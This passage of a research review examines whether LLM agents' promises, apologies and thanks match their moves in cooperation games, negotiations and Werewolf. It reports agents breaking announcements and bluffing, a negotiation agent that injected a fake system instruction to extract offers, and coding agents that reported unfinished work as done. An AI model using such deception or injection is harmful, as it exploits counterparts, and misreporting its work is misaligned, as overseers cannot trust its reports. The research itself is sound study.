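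Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers ran each condition only a few times and did not report how much the results varied. They also ran the condition with no messages and no manager in two separate experiments. DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64% of cases in the first and 97% in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% and 55.5%. Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between conditions are therefore hard to interpret.

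In experiments with elected managers, agents also privately offered rewards for votes. Agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. A model that usually keeps its public promises about contributions may be much less likely to keep a private deal.

### How partners respond to a false signal

The damage a false promise does depends on how others react to it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied this in a four-player stag hunt, a game in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone takes part. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts the stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts a hare.

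Before each of the five rounds, every agent broadcast one word. The researchers replaced one of the four agents with a fixed script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted the hare. The experiment tests how language models respond to a partner that deceives them. Because the deception was scripted, it is not evidence of how often language models deceive.

The script's promise never changed, so it carried no information. After the first round, the other agents could see that the script had lied. If it kept hunting the hare, they would get 3 points for doing the same and none for hunting the stag. The share of them that hunted the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, and averaged 50% over the game.

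That average combines two opposite reactions. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek V3 switched to hunting hares for the rest of every game. Qwen2.5 72B did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama 3.3 70B in 3 of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, and those that kept trying to cooperate earned 0.45.

In one game, Qwen gave more weight to friendly words than to a record of betrayal. By the fifth round, it had noted in its private reasoning that one player consistently hunted the hare. It still chose the stag, reasoning that the "repeated use of cooperative words might indicate a growing trust among the players". The most common measure of cooperation would count Qwen's stag hunting in its favour, even though the hunts had no chance of success and each one lost Qwen 3 points.

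GPT-4o sometimes acted from the start as if it distrusted promises to cooperate. In one set of games, it hunted the hare in the first round in 8 of 13 cases, before any other player had defected.

El Mir and colleagues also tried a script that always said "stag" but hunted the hare only half the time. The other agents hunted the stag in 61% of their decisions, and all four players did so in 12% of rounds. The script earned 2.64 points per round and its partners 2.37. Its message still didn't indicate what it would do, but cooperating half the time kept more of its partners trying to cooperate.

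### Calibrating a promise

These experiments make it risky to apply one rate of promise-keeping to every agent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that neutral Gemma agents kept their promises to cooperate about 99% of the time, and deceptive ones about 17%. If an agent that promises to cooperate is equally likely to be either type, the average rate is about 58%, which is far from the rate for either type.

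A record of moves can quickly distinguish a deceptive agent from a neutral one, even when some moves are accidentally reversed. If each move has a 10% chance of being reversed, a neutral agent will appear to break about 11% of its promises (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), and a deceptive agent about 76% (0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1). Assuming that each break is independent, one broken promise raises the probability that the agent is deceptive from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. Other agents should then give its next promise very little weight, even if it is warmly worded.

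An estimate of how often a model breaks its announcements has to come from the setting where you plan to use the estimate. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in one game and 96.7% in another. The rate can also change between rounds of the same game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the public goods game and only 17% in the second.

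## Apologies and thanks followed by defection

People tend to expect better behaviour from someone who has just apologised, even though apologising and then defecting breaks no promise. In a November 2026 study, Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether that expectation holds for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3. They collected 8,640 records, each covering two agents in a prisoner's dilemma.

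### How the apology experiment worked

The agents never played the round they apologised for. The researchers wrote its outcome into the prompt, for example by telling an agent that it had defected while its opponent cooperated. This let them test all four possible outcomes equally often. Each trial then had three steps:

1. Each agent decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list: remorse, repairing trust, future strategic benefit, politeness, no responsibility, or other.
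2. The software showed each agent the other's decision, message and reason.
3. A separate prompt asked each agent for its next move, and the trial ended.

The game used penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the conventional version, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and its partner got 10. A "mild" version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and a "harsh" version also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

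In most of the trials (7,680), the agents were also told about an invented earlier round and who had apologised after it. In another 480 they were given no such history, and in the last 480 they could compensate their partners. Both agents in a trial always ran on the same model, so the results do not show how, for example, Claude would respond to an apology from Mistral.

### When the models apologised

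GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and seldom when they had cooperated. When the prompt included an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited, and Gemini 97 points more often. The difference was only 14 points for Claude. Mistral's apologies are weak evidence of who defected, because it apologised 11 points less often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited, and it apologised every time in both situations when the prompt did not include an earlier round.

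Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version, where each agent still lost 5 points. The loss alone may have prompted the apologies, since neither agent had done anything wrong.

Claude was also more likely to apologise if its partner had returned an earlier apology. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23% if only Claude had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%.

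### What the agents did next

The table shows how often Claude and Mistral cooperated in the next round, with and without an apology. Of the trials it combines, 94% had an earlier round and the rest did not.

| Model and previous outcome | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had exploited its partner | 73% | 41% |
| Claude and its partner had both defected | 79% | 51% |
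| Claude's partner had exploited it | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral and its partner had both defected | 49% | 94% |

Whether apologies went with more or less cooperation differed between the two models and within Claude. Claude agents cooperated more often when they apologised after their own defection, but less often when they apologised after being the victim. After mutual defection, Mistral agents cooperated far more often when they did not apologise.

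Combining data from different models can hide the differences between them. Suppose you observe Claude and Mistral agents after mutual defection, and each model supplies half of the apologies and half of the cases without an apology. The agents would cooperate after 64% of the apologies and about 73% of the other cases. You would conclude that an apology is a weak sign of defection, which is wrong for Claude and greatly understates the link for Mistral.

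GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated in 96% to 100% of trials after apologising for a defection. But they apologised after almost every defection, so there are too few defections without an apology to show whether apologising predicts cooperation. If a model always apologises after defecting, an observer who saw the defection learns nothing more from the apology.

Their partners were less forgiving, cooperating in only 66% of trials after GPT-5.5 exploited them and apologised, and in 46% after Gemini did. An agent that apologised and then cooperated could therefore receive the full 10-point penalty, so a low rate of mutual cooperation after an apology does not necessarily mean that the apologising agent defected again.

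The starkest mismatch between apology and action came from Mistral agents whose partners had exploited them. In all 30 of these trials without an earlier round, both agents apologised and then both defected. With an earlier round, both cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, nearly all of them among the 120 where both had cooperated in the earlier round. Mistral apologised almost every time regardless of what had happened in the earlier round, so the apology didn't help predict which pairs would cooperate, while the earlier round did.

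A typical Mistral message from the compensation trials was "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." In one trial, both agents wrote exactly this sentence and then switched moves, so the agent that had defected cooperated and the agent that had cooperated defected. Any lexical measure or LLM judge that saw only these messages would have to give both agents the same score.

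The victim's words may be partly consistent with its move. An agent that cooperated and received a 10-point penalty could well "regret" cooperating and therefore defect. The promise of future cooperation is harder to explain by regret. Some agents also described defection as the cooperative option, so confusion may account for part of the mismatch.

### Why the associations are not causal

The agents chose whether to apologise, so the trials with apologies may differ from the others in ways that also affect cooperation. For example, Claude apologised most when both agents had apologised before, and it might have cooperated more in those trials anyway because the history was friendlier. This could explain some of the difference between 73% and 41%.

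The two-prompt design would make a causal test fairly easy. Because the prompt for the next move restates everything the agent needs to know, researchers could insert or delete an apology at random and leave the rest unchanged. Lorè and colleagues similarly replaced one message and kept the history of the game fixed. Researchers could delete an agent's own apology to test whether having apologised makes it more likely to cooperate, or delete its partner's to test whether receiving an apology does.

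Another difficulty is that many messages contained more than an apology. One Gemini agent apologised, promised to cooperate ("I will choose OptionB next round"), and did so. A Mistral agent expressed regret and wrote, "Let's cooperate next round," but both agents then defected. The cooperation rates combine apologies with and without such additions, so it is unclear from them how much of any association with cooperation comes from the apology itself.

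### "Repair trust" as a reason

After exploiting a partner, agents from all four models gave "repair trust" as a reason for apologising. This reason implies that the agent intends to behave better, but what followed varied widely. With Claude, both agents cooperated in about 74% of these trials and both defected in about 21%. With Mistral, the figures were about 23% and 49%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs often both cooperated, but in a substantial share of trials the agent that had apologised cooperated and its partner defected.

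After mutual defection, the same reason was followed by mutual cooperation in about 80% of Claude's trials and nearly all of GPT-5.5's and Gemini's. Both Mistral agents cooperated in about 40% of trials and both defected in about another 40%.

Mistral agents that instead chose "no responsibility" after mutual defection mostly went on to mutual cooperation. A Mistral agent that denied responsibility would therefore be a better partner than one that said it wanted to repair trust.

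Each agent picked its reason after deciding whether to apologise, and its partner saw the reason before the next move. The reason is therefore better understood as part of the message than as an account of why the agent apologised.

### Apologies with compensation

In the compensation trials, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. If agent i transfers cᵢ points and agent j transfers cⱼ, agent i's penalty becomes:

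new penalty = old penalty + cᵢ − cⱼ

For example, an agent that has exploited its partner has a penalty of 0, and the partner has 10. A transfer of 5 gives them 5 each. One Gemini agent made this transfer, explaining that it was "sharing the penalty equally", and both agents then cooperated.

No agent paid after cooperating. After mutual defection, Mistral paid in all 30 trials and the other models never did. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had exploited its partner. The last three columns count only the trials with a payment.

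| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Partner cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation always followed a payment from GPT-5.5 or Gemini but almost never followed one from Mistral. Mistral's partners were mostly responsible, cooperating in only one trial while Mistral cooperated in 18. After mutual defection, Mistral's payments averaged 2.0 points, and both agents defected in 21 of the 30 trials.

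In Claude's trials, both agents cooperated less often when there was a payment (three of 14 trials, or 21%) than when there wasn't (nine of 16, or 56%). With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that payment is a sign of a more cooperative agent.

Gemini's trials suggest that a payment can influence the partner even when it doesn't help predict whether the payer will cooperate. Gemini cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not it had paid, but its partner cooperated in all eight trials with a payment and only four of the 22 without one. If payment and the partner's response were unrelated, a split this extreme would occur only about once in 12,000 repetitions of the experiment. In one trial without a payment, Gemini wrote, "I promise to cooperate next round," and kept its promise, but its partner defected. Payments may have persuaded partners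 when words alone did not, although something else about those eight trials could also explain the difference.

### Does a cost make an apology reliable?

Compensation can separate cooperators from defectors only if paying it is worthwhile for the cooperators alone, and the payments in this experiment were generally too small for that. Suppose that a payment persuades a partner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected, and that one move remains:

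- With the conventional penalties, a payer that plans to cooperate will get 2 instead of 10, so it saves 8 points. A payer that plans to defect will get 0 instead of 6, so it saves 6. Only a payment of between 6 and 8 points is worthwhile for the cooperator alone.
- With the mild penalties, each kind of payer saves 8 points, so no payment separates them.
- With the harsh penalties, the cooperator saves 5 points and the defector saves 8. Any payment that is worthwhile for the cooperator is therefore worthwhile for the defector too.

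The average payments after exploitation, 3.5 to 5.0 points, were low enough for a defector to profit from making them. The calculation would change if agents expected many more rounds, because a cooperator would then have more to gain from restoring trust. Agents might have expected this, since the prompt described the game as repeated.

The results from Claude and Mistral are therefore compatible with the theory of costly signals, but they are evidence against a looser version of it, that you can trust an agent because it gave something up. The perfect records of GPT-5.5 and Gemini do not support the looser version, because both models also cooperated consistently after mutual defection, when they apologised without giving anything up.

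Offering compensation did not stop agents from giving free apologies either. Mistral agents whose partners had exploited them apologised in all 30 trials, transferred nothing and then defected every time. Their partners cooperated in 21 of those trials and so received the 10-point penalty. (Mistral ran through a different service and with a different temperature setting in the compensation trials, so small differences from its earlier results may have nothing to do with compensation.)

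### Thanks and acknowledgments

A comparable test for thanks would compare what agents in the same situation do after sending a thank-you with what they do after sending a message without one. No study of LLM agents appears to have done this. Tirapongprasert and colleagues paired messages with moves but looked for promises and false excuses. Tessera and colleagues counted thanks and acknowledgments but compared them with the team's reward, not with what the speaker did next.

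LLMs can probably detect courtesy well enough to test whether it predicts cooperation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) labelled messages from a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Its LLM judges agreed closely with experts on which messages contained apologies or compliments. However, its eight categories did not include thanks, and it tested what the messages predicted only in games between people.

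The evidence on agreement is better. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both made their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything that round. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and played 2,880 rounds.

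An LLM judge found that agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of rounds. They did so in 41.7% of the rounds in which they asked for too much and in about one in eight of the others. Human annotators agreed with the judge only moderately, so these rates are approximate. Yao and colleagues compare some of the cases to sycophancy, in which "agreement language functions as social lubrication" and leaves the speaker's plan unchanged.

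Many of these broken agreements may not have been defections. In some transcripts, the agent that proposed a split later worked out its purchase from scratch and did not mention the proposal in its private reasoning, which looks like forgetting. In others, the agent switched to a purchase that would earn it more after its partner had accepted the proposal, which is closer to defection. Showing one pair of models each other's projects barely reduced how often they abandoned agreements, from 14.8% to 13.8%, so a lack of information was not the main cause.

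The same experiment gives good reason to take agreements seriously. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that could not. But an agreement in this game usually specified who would take what, which makes it a promise under this report's definitions.

Acknowledgments can also help agents divide work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same software, with each agent working on a separate copy. In the successful runs where agents divided the roles, both explicitly acknowledged the split. A one-sided announcement was easier for the partner to miss or misunderstand. The researchers base this on examples and do not report how often pairs succeeded with and without an acknowledgment. The acknowledgments also confirmed specific plans,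 so they don't show that a bare "got it" helps.

An agent can also confirm work it has not done. One agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the combined code. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% to agents that broke their promises or whose partners could not verify that they had kept them. These agents shared a goal, so an agent that broke a promise did not necessarily benefit from doing so.

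Empty courtesies also appear in cooperative tasks. In the conversation games of *MT-PingEval* (2026), where agents had to combine private information, models used part of their limited message budget on apologies and uncritical agreement that did not advance the task. This wasted effort but involved no defection.

### From apologies to thanks

The apology experiment shows that a model can produce a conventional courtesy in every trial of a certain kind and still defect in every one. A score based on thanks could fail in the same way, so anyone who uses one has to check it separately for each model and each kind of situation.

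The experiment does not show how often agents defect after thanking a partner, or whether thanks makes defection more or less likely. Agents usually apologise after doing harm but give thanks after a favour, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that the partner has just cooperated. Two agents that have just cooperated will probably do so again, so a test of thanks would have to control for past moves.

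A more revealing case is an agent that thanks a cooperative partner it has just exploited. The agent might then return to cooperation, or the thanks might encourage the partner to keep cooperating while the agent defects again. Researchers could test this with Ufeoshi and colleagues' method by telling agents that they had exploited a partner, adding a thank-you to a random half of the prompts, and counting how many agents in each half defect again.

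## Whether courtesy predicts or improves results

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) found that changes in how politely two allies wrote to each other in the board game *Diplomacy* helped predict when one would betray the other. But human players sometimes thank a partner just before attacking. In one of the study's examples, the player running Austria answered an ally's plan with "Happy to follow through. And—thank you Bruder!" and then invaded the ally's territory.

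### Changes in politeness before a betrayal

In *Diplomacy*, seven players fight for control of Europe at the time of the First World War. They negotiate, mostly in private, and then all submit their orders at the same time. The game has no dice, and a player often has too few armies to win a battle alone, so alliances matter a great deal. A player can order an army to support an ally's attack, which leaves a record of who helped whom.

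Niculae and colleagues used these records to find friendships and betrayals in 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. A friendship required at least two consecutive acts of support that the other player returned, over at least three seasons of game time. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts. They matched each betrayal with a friendship that was of similar length, was at a similar stage of the game, and never ended in betrayal. They scored only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping the betrayer.

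The first test was whether the messages showed which friendships would end in betrayal. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the matched friendships, and future victims talked more about plans than their betrayers did. The evidence on politeness was weaker. Betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims on average, but a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time by chance. A program that used the best cues, which did not include politeness, was right about 57% of seasons, compared with 52% for always guessing that the friendship would last.

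Politeness helped predict how soon a betrayal would come. As the betrayal approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite, until the victim was the more polite of the two.

| | Over the whole friendship | Just before the betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | Betrayer, slightly | Victim |
| More positive | Betrayer | Betrayer |
| Talks more about plans | Victim | Victim |

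An average over the whole friendship hides most of the reversal because it combines the two periods. Comparing each player's latest messages with that player's earlier ones could reveal it.

The warning is weak, however. In this test, 14% of the seasons came immediately before a betrayal. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of betrayals it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for flagging every season. In a sample of 100 seasons, 14 of them just before a betrayal, a program that raised 31 alarms, seven of them correct, would score about 0.31. An alarm from it would raise the probability of imminent betrayal from 14% to 23%. Of the real program's false alarms, 39% were only slightly early, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

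The program did better than the victims, but the comparison is unfair to people because the researchers had selected cases in which the victim failed to see the attack coming.

The study can't establish why politeness changed. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a betrayer who has planned the attack may use politeness to deceive, or that the victim's impolite requests may make the alliance less valuable and hasten its end. The victim may also sense trouble and write more politely to keep the ally. These explanations depend on human motives and emotions, so LLM agents may not show the same pattern. Testing this would require a record of how each pair of agents normally writes, because Zhang and colleagues found that a model's hedging can change with its partner.

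### Warmth in an AI negotiation competition

The best evidence that courtesy improves results for LLM agents comes from a negotiation competition run by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), participants from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the competition took place in February 2025. The final round had three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

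The researchers defined warmth as being friendly, sympathetic and sociable while showing an understanding of the other side's needs. An agent's warmth came from its prompt, so it described the agent's general approach as well as its choice of words. The researchers also analysed the language of the negotiations and found that warmer agents expressed more positivity and gratitude and asked more questions. All three were strongly associated with reaching deals and with better results. This is the most direct evidence that expressing gratitude is associated with success in negotiations between LLM agents.

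The scoring helps explain why warmth was also associated with claiming more value. In price negotiations, each agent scored the amount by which the deal beat its best alternative, or zero if it reached no deal. Suppose a ruthless agent gains $40 from each deal but reaches one in only half of its negotiations, while a warm agent gains $30 and reaches a deal in 90%. The ruthless agent averages $20 per negotiation and the warm one $27.

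Real agents showed a similar pattern. Aggressive agents sometimes won good terms, but their negotiations were more likely to end without a deal. One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away. When a price negotiation has room for agreement, warmth that prevents a breakdown benefits both sides, even if the warm agent acts only in its own interest.

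The polite wording may not have caused the deals. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and a prompt that asks for empathy may also lead an agent to ask better questions or make more concessions. Gratitude can also result from progress, since an agent has more reason to thank a partner who has just made a good offer. The competition also measured the impression an agent made on its counterpart, and warmth could improve that score without changing the terms of the deal.

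The setting was also narrow, since every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The results therefore show how one model responded to copies of itself with different instructions. Each negotiation was also a single encounter. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

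### Agreement and fair dealing

The competition gives some support to the idea that courtesy causes agreement, meaning that adding it to the same offers produces more deals. Courtesy would also be a sign of fair dealing if the agents that use it were more honest or left their partners a better share. The competition doesn't show this, because its measures covered value claimed, value created, the counterpart's impression and the number of messages, but not whether an agent told the truth.

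One agent, "Therapist 2.0", used warmth as a tactic. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all else and said, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." According to MIT Sloan, the prompt also told it to use what it learned from listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". The agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value for both sides and making a good impression. Its partners benefited from its approach, but they could not tell from its kindness that it also aimed to take as much as possible.

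Another agent, "Inject+Voss", shows that a bad impression can be informative. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers from their opening to their best. It told them the answers "will not be visible to me", then used the answers against them. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it made. Someone choosing agents by the impressions they made would have avoided this one and chosen "Therapist 2.0".

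Checking whether a negotiator deals fairly therefore requires comparing its claims with its private information, as Zhu and colleagues did in PieArena.

### Rewriting only the words

The Werewolf experiment by Li and colleagues gets closer to testing whether polite wording has an effect of its own. It measured trust and votes instead of deals. In each turn, an agent first chose the content of its remark in a structured form, such as a recommendation that Player 1 vote to execute Player 2. The model then turned this into a sentence. The researchers could rewrite the sentence while keeping the content as it was:

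1. They played 30 games and saved the state of each game at the start of every day.
2. They replayed each day with one player's remarks rewritten in a chosen style.
3. They repeated this for every living player, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.
4. They compared the other players' votes, night actions and trust ratings with those in the original game.

A blunt version might begin, "P1, vote to execute P2 today." The polite version added "let's stick together on this one", which is positive politeness in Brown and Levinson's terms. Both versions then gave the same reason.

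The model could give different answers to identical prompts, even on its least random setting, so the researchers also replayed each day without rewriting anything. In the politeness experiment, 16.0% of the other players' votes still changed. Without this control, the researchers might have concluded that politeness changed about 15% of votes.

| Style of the rewritten player's remarks | Votes that differed from the original game |
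|---|---|
| No rewriting | 16.0% |
| All blunt | 17.0% |
| All polite | 14.6% |
| Blunt to trusted listeners, polite to others | 15.3% |
| Polite to trusted listeners, blunt to others | 15.0% |

None of the differences from the control was statistically significant. Trust ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, changed by 0.62 points on average without rewriting, and no style increased that change by more than 0.01 points. Bluntness seemed to change slightly more night actions, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

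The politeness experiment accounts for 2,890 of the study's 4,335 replays. The other 1,445 tested simpler and richer vocabulary and sentence structure. These changes didn't affect trust either. The control in this experiment, a neutral paraphrase, changed 14.2% of votes. Simpler and richer language each changed about four percentage points more, but again neither difference was statistically significant after correction.

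The main trust measure counted the size of each change but ignored its direction, so it could miss a small shift in one direction. For example, a drop that offsets part of a random rise makes the total change smaller. In an exploratory analysis of direction, polite wording lowered village players' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points. This effect is tiny and was not corrected for multiple tests, but it does not support the idea that politeness increases trust.

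The experiment left out negative politeness because hedging also makes a claim less certain, and off-record hints because the rewriting usually lost the original meaning. It did not test thanks or apologies separately. The "all blunt" condition was also a weak test, since most remarks were already blunt and rewriting failed in 11% of cases, which kept their original wording.

The other limits make it risky to generalise. All the players used one DeepSeek model in one game, and each replay covered a single day. Two researchers agreed poorly on whether the polite rewrites kept the original meaning, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14. Politeness might matter more over many days, or in a game where players can choose their partners.

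### What politeness revealed about the speaker

In a separate set of 30 Werewolf games without rewriting, politeness was almost no help in identifying a player's role. Werewolves were blunt in 87% of the remarks that threatened someone's face and ordinary villagers in 88%, so one such remark that wasn't blunt would raise the probability that a player is a werewolf from 50% to only about 52%.

Politeness may have reflected how much the speaker trusted the listener. Village players used positive politeness in 5% of their remarks to the listeners they trusted least and 33% of those to the listeners they trusted most. However, the 33% comes from only 12 remarks, and the pattern was not quite statistically significant when the researchers compared remarks of the same type by the same speaker in the same game. If further data confirm the pattern, courtesy could indicate whom an agent regards as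 an ally.

The Werewolf and negotiation results can both be right. Warmth in the negotiation competition included listening and asking questions, which can change the offers that agents make. Negotiators, unlike Werewolf players, could also walk away from a rude speaker. Researchers could test these explanations by fixing every offer in a negotiation, rewriting only the tone, and counting how many negotiations still end in a deal.

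### Friendly posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Courtesy is common there and has no obvious connection with winning a game. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from the network's first days in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. About 56% of the posts devoted to greetings and community life had a positive tone, compared with 25% of posts overall. The agents gave about 305 upvotes for every downvote.

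This friendliness rarely led to conversation. Agents replied to a comment only once for every 25 comments they left on posts. Reciprocity was also low. When one agent had responded to another, the other had responded to it at some point in only 12.9% of cases.

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found somewhat higher reciprocity, 19.7%, during Moltbook's first three and a half days. Reciprocity in some human social networks ranges from 30% to 70%, though those figures may be based on different kinds of links. Over the same three and a half days, 93.5% of Moltbook comments received no reply.

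Some of the friendly messages weren't responses to anything in particular. A third of all messages were exact duplicates, including 1,557 copies of one that began, "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact". A reader who saw that message once might take it for a thoughtful acknowledgment, and a lexical measure that classified it as one would count every copy.

An agent that ignores a comment takes nothing from the agent that wrote it, so low reciprocity isn't defection. Most comments on any large forum may need no answer. The Moltbook data also come from a brief period of rapid growth and heavy spam, and people may have written or directed some of the posts. The data are therefore better evidence that friendly language can exist without sustained exchange than of how LLM agents treat one another.

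### Cooperative language in conversations with ChatGPT

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, looked for a similar gap in 15,881 conversations between a person and ChatGPT and 10,784 between two people. They counted signals of cooperation, such as warmth and softening, and measured how closely each message matched the one before it. The match score averages four similarities: shared vocabulary, the rate of function words such as "the" and "of", the rate of rapport markers such as thanks and apologies, and emotional tone.

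ChatGPT expressed more emotion and warmth than its users, while users contributed more of the questions, reasoning and other language that organised the discussion. Pairs of people shared this work almost equally. The match between messages fell early in both sets of conversations, then levelled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT.

More softening, such as hedges, apologies, thanks and indirect requests, went with a closer match in the next message when people talked to each other, but with a looser match when ChatGPT used it. Language that gave the other party some control, such as "Should I call someone for you?", went with a closer match in both cases.

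These associations are statistically significant mainly because there were so many messages. If ChatGPT added five softening markers per hundred words, the study's coefficient implies that a match score of 0.38 would fall to about 0.374, which is too small a difference to help judge a single conversation.

Some of the contrast may come from the different kinds of conversation. The ChatGPT users were mostly asking an assistant for something, while the human pairs were chatting as equals about topics they had been given background reading on. Mitiaeva and Xiao compared the speakers within each set to reduce this problem, and their results held when they controlled for message length and changes of topic. But a person seeking help will naturally ask more questions than an assistant does, whether or not the assistant is cooperative.

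Matching language is also a poor substitute for cooperative work. Suppose a user asks, "How do I stop my screen from going dark?" and ChatGPT answers, "Open Settings, choose Display, and set the timer to Never." The answer solves the problem, though it shares hardly any words with the question. A reply that sympathetically repeated the question would be less helpful, even though it would match the user's wording more closely. To find out whether ChatGPT helped, researchers would have to check whether users got what they asked for.

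## Deception, confusion and measurement error

An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects may be trying to deceive its partner. It may also have misunderstood the payoffs or changed its plan, or the researchers may have misread its message. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that flips two coins. One determines whether the program will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the flips are independent, so the program doesn't hide the trade in order to gain from it.

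### Conditions for strategic deception

A language-action mismatch is strategic if four things are true when the agent sends its message:

1. The agent understands the payoffs, so it knows which move hurts its partner.
2. It already intends to make that move.
3. It expects the message to affect what its partner does.
4. It stands to gain if its partner believes the message.

Words like "understands" needn't imply that an agent is conscious. An agent "understands" the payoffs in this sense if its choices change appropriately when the payoffs change.

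In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the payoffs of the two moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that "defect" became the cooperative move. When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, two models from 2024, chose "cooperate" in the first round of all 20 runs, with or without the swap. When Ong removed the name and called the moves X and Y, both models usually chose whichever move was cooperative under the payoffs. After the swap, they did so in 70% to 100% of runs. In the swapped game with the original labels, an agent could therefore say "I'll cooperate", choose "cooperate" and exploit its partner without meaning to.

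Whether an agent could have intended its move when it wrote its message depends partly on the order of the prompts. The agents studied by Tirapongprasert and colleagues chose a move before writing, so those that promised to cooperate but defected had already chosen to defect. In the apology experiment, agents wrote first and chose later, so when they apologised they may not yet have made a choice they could hide.

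Shkolnikov gives the example of a guessing game in which a user asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. An answer of 7 doesn't show that the model had picked 7 at the start. If you randomly sample the final answer several times, with everything before it unchanged, the model can give different numbers, so it can't have settled on one beforehand.

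An agent's private plan gives better evidence of deception. *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis by Shi (2026), reports how often agents in the repeated games planned a different action from the one they announced. This was true of 99.9% of the announcements that GPT-5.2 broke in the diner's dilemma, but only 4.5% of those it broke in the game that needs at least one volunteer. In the volunteer game, it typically planned to volunteer, said so, and withdrew after seeing that others had volunteered too. Like other private reasoning, the plan may not match whatever produced the final choice. An activation probe could provide a separate check if it could detect the choice before the agent stated it.

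Researchers can test whether an agent expects its message to affect its partner by changing what the partner knows or sees. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that calling a behaviour strategic requires knowing what the agent would do in other situations. The paper mentions the stick insect, whose appearance misleads observers but isn't a good example of strategic deception. In some of Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, changing what the listener knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer. Researchers could test apologies in a similar way by telling some agents that their partner won't see the message before moving. If those agents apologised as often as the others, the apologies would probably not be attempts to influence the partner.

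The models' reasoning provides weaker evidence about whether broken announcements were deliberate. In the experiment where they wrote the announcements themselves, Shi and colleagues had an LLM judge score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements from 1 (no awareness of deception) to 5 (strategic awareness). For most models, most scores were low. A model might know that it is misleading its partner without saying so in its reasoning, but these results don't support calling most of the broken announcements deliberate.

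*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* suggests that agents sometimes misrepresent their intentions even without an explicit incentive to deceive. In its simulated conflict, false statements included bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack it didn't carry out. Permission to lie raised the share of false statements from 44% to 65%, mostly because agents more often named one target and attacked another.

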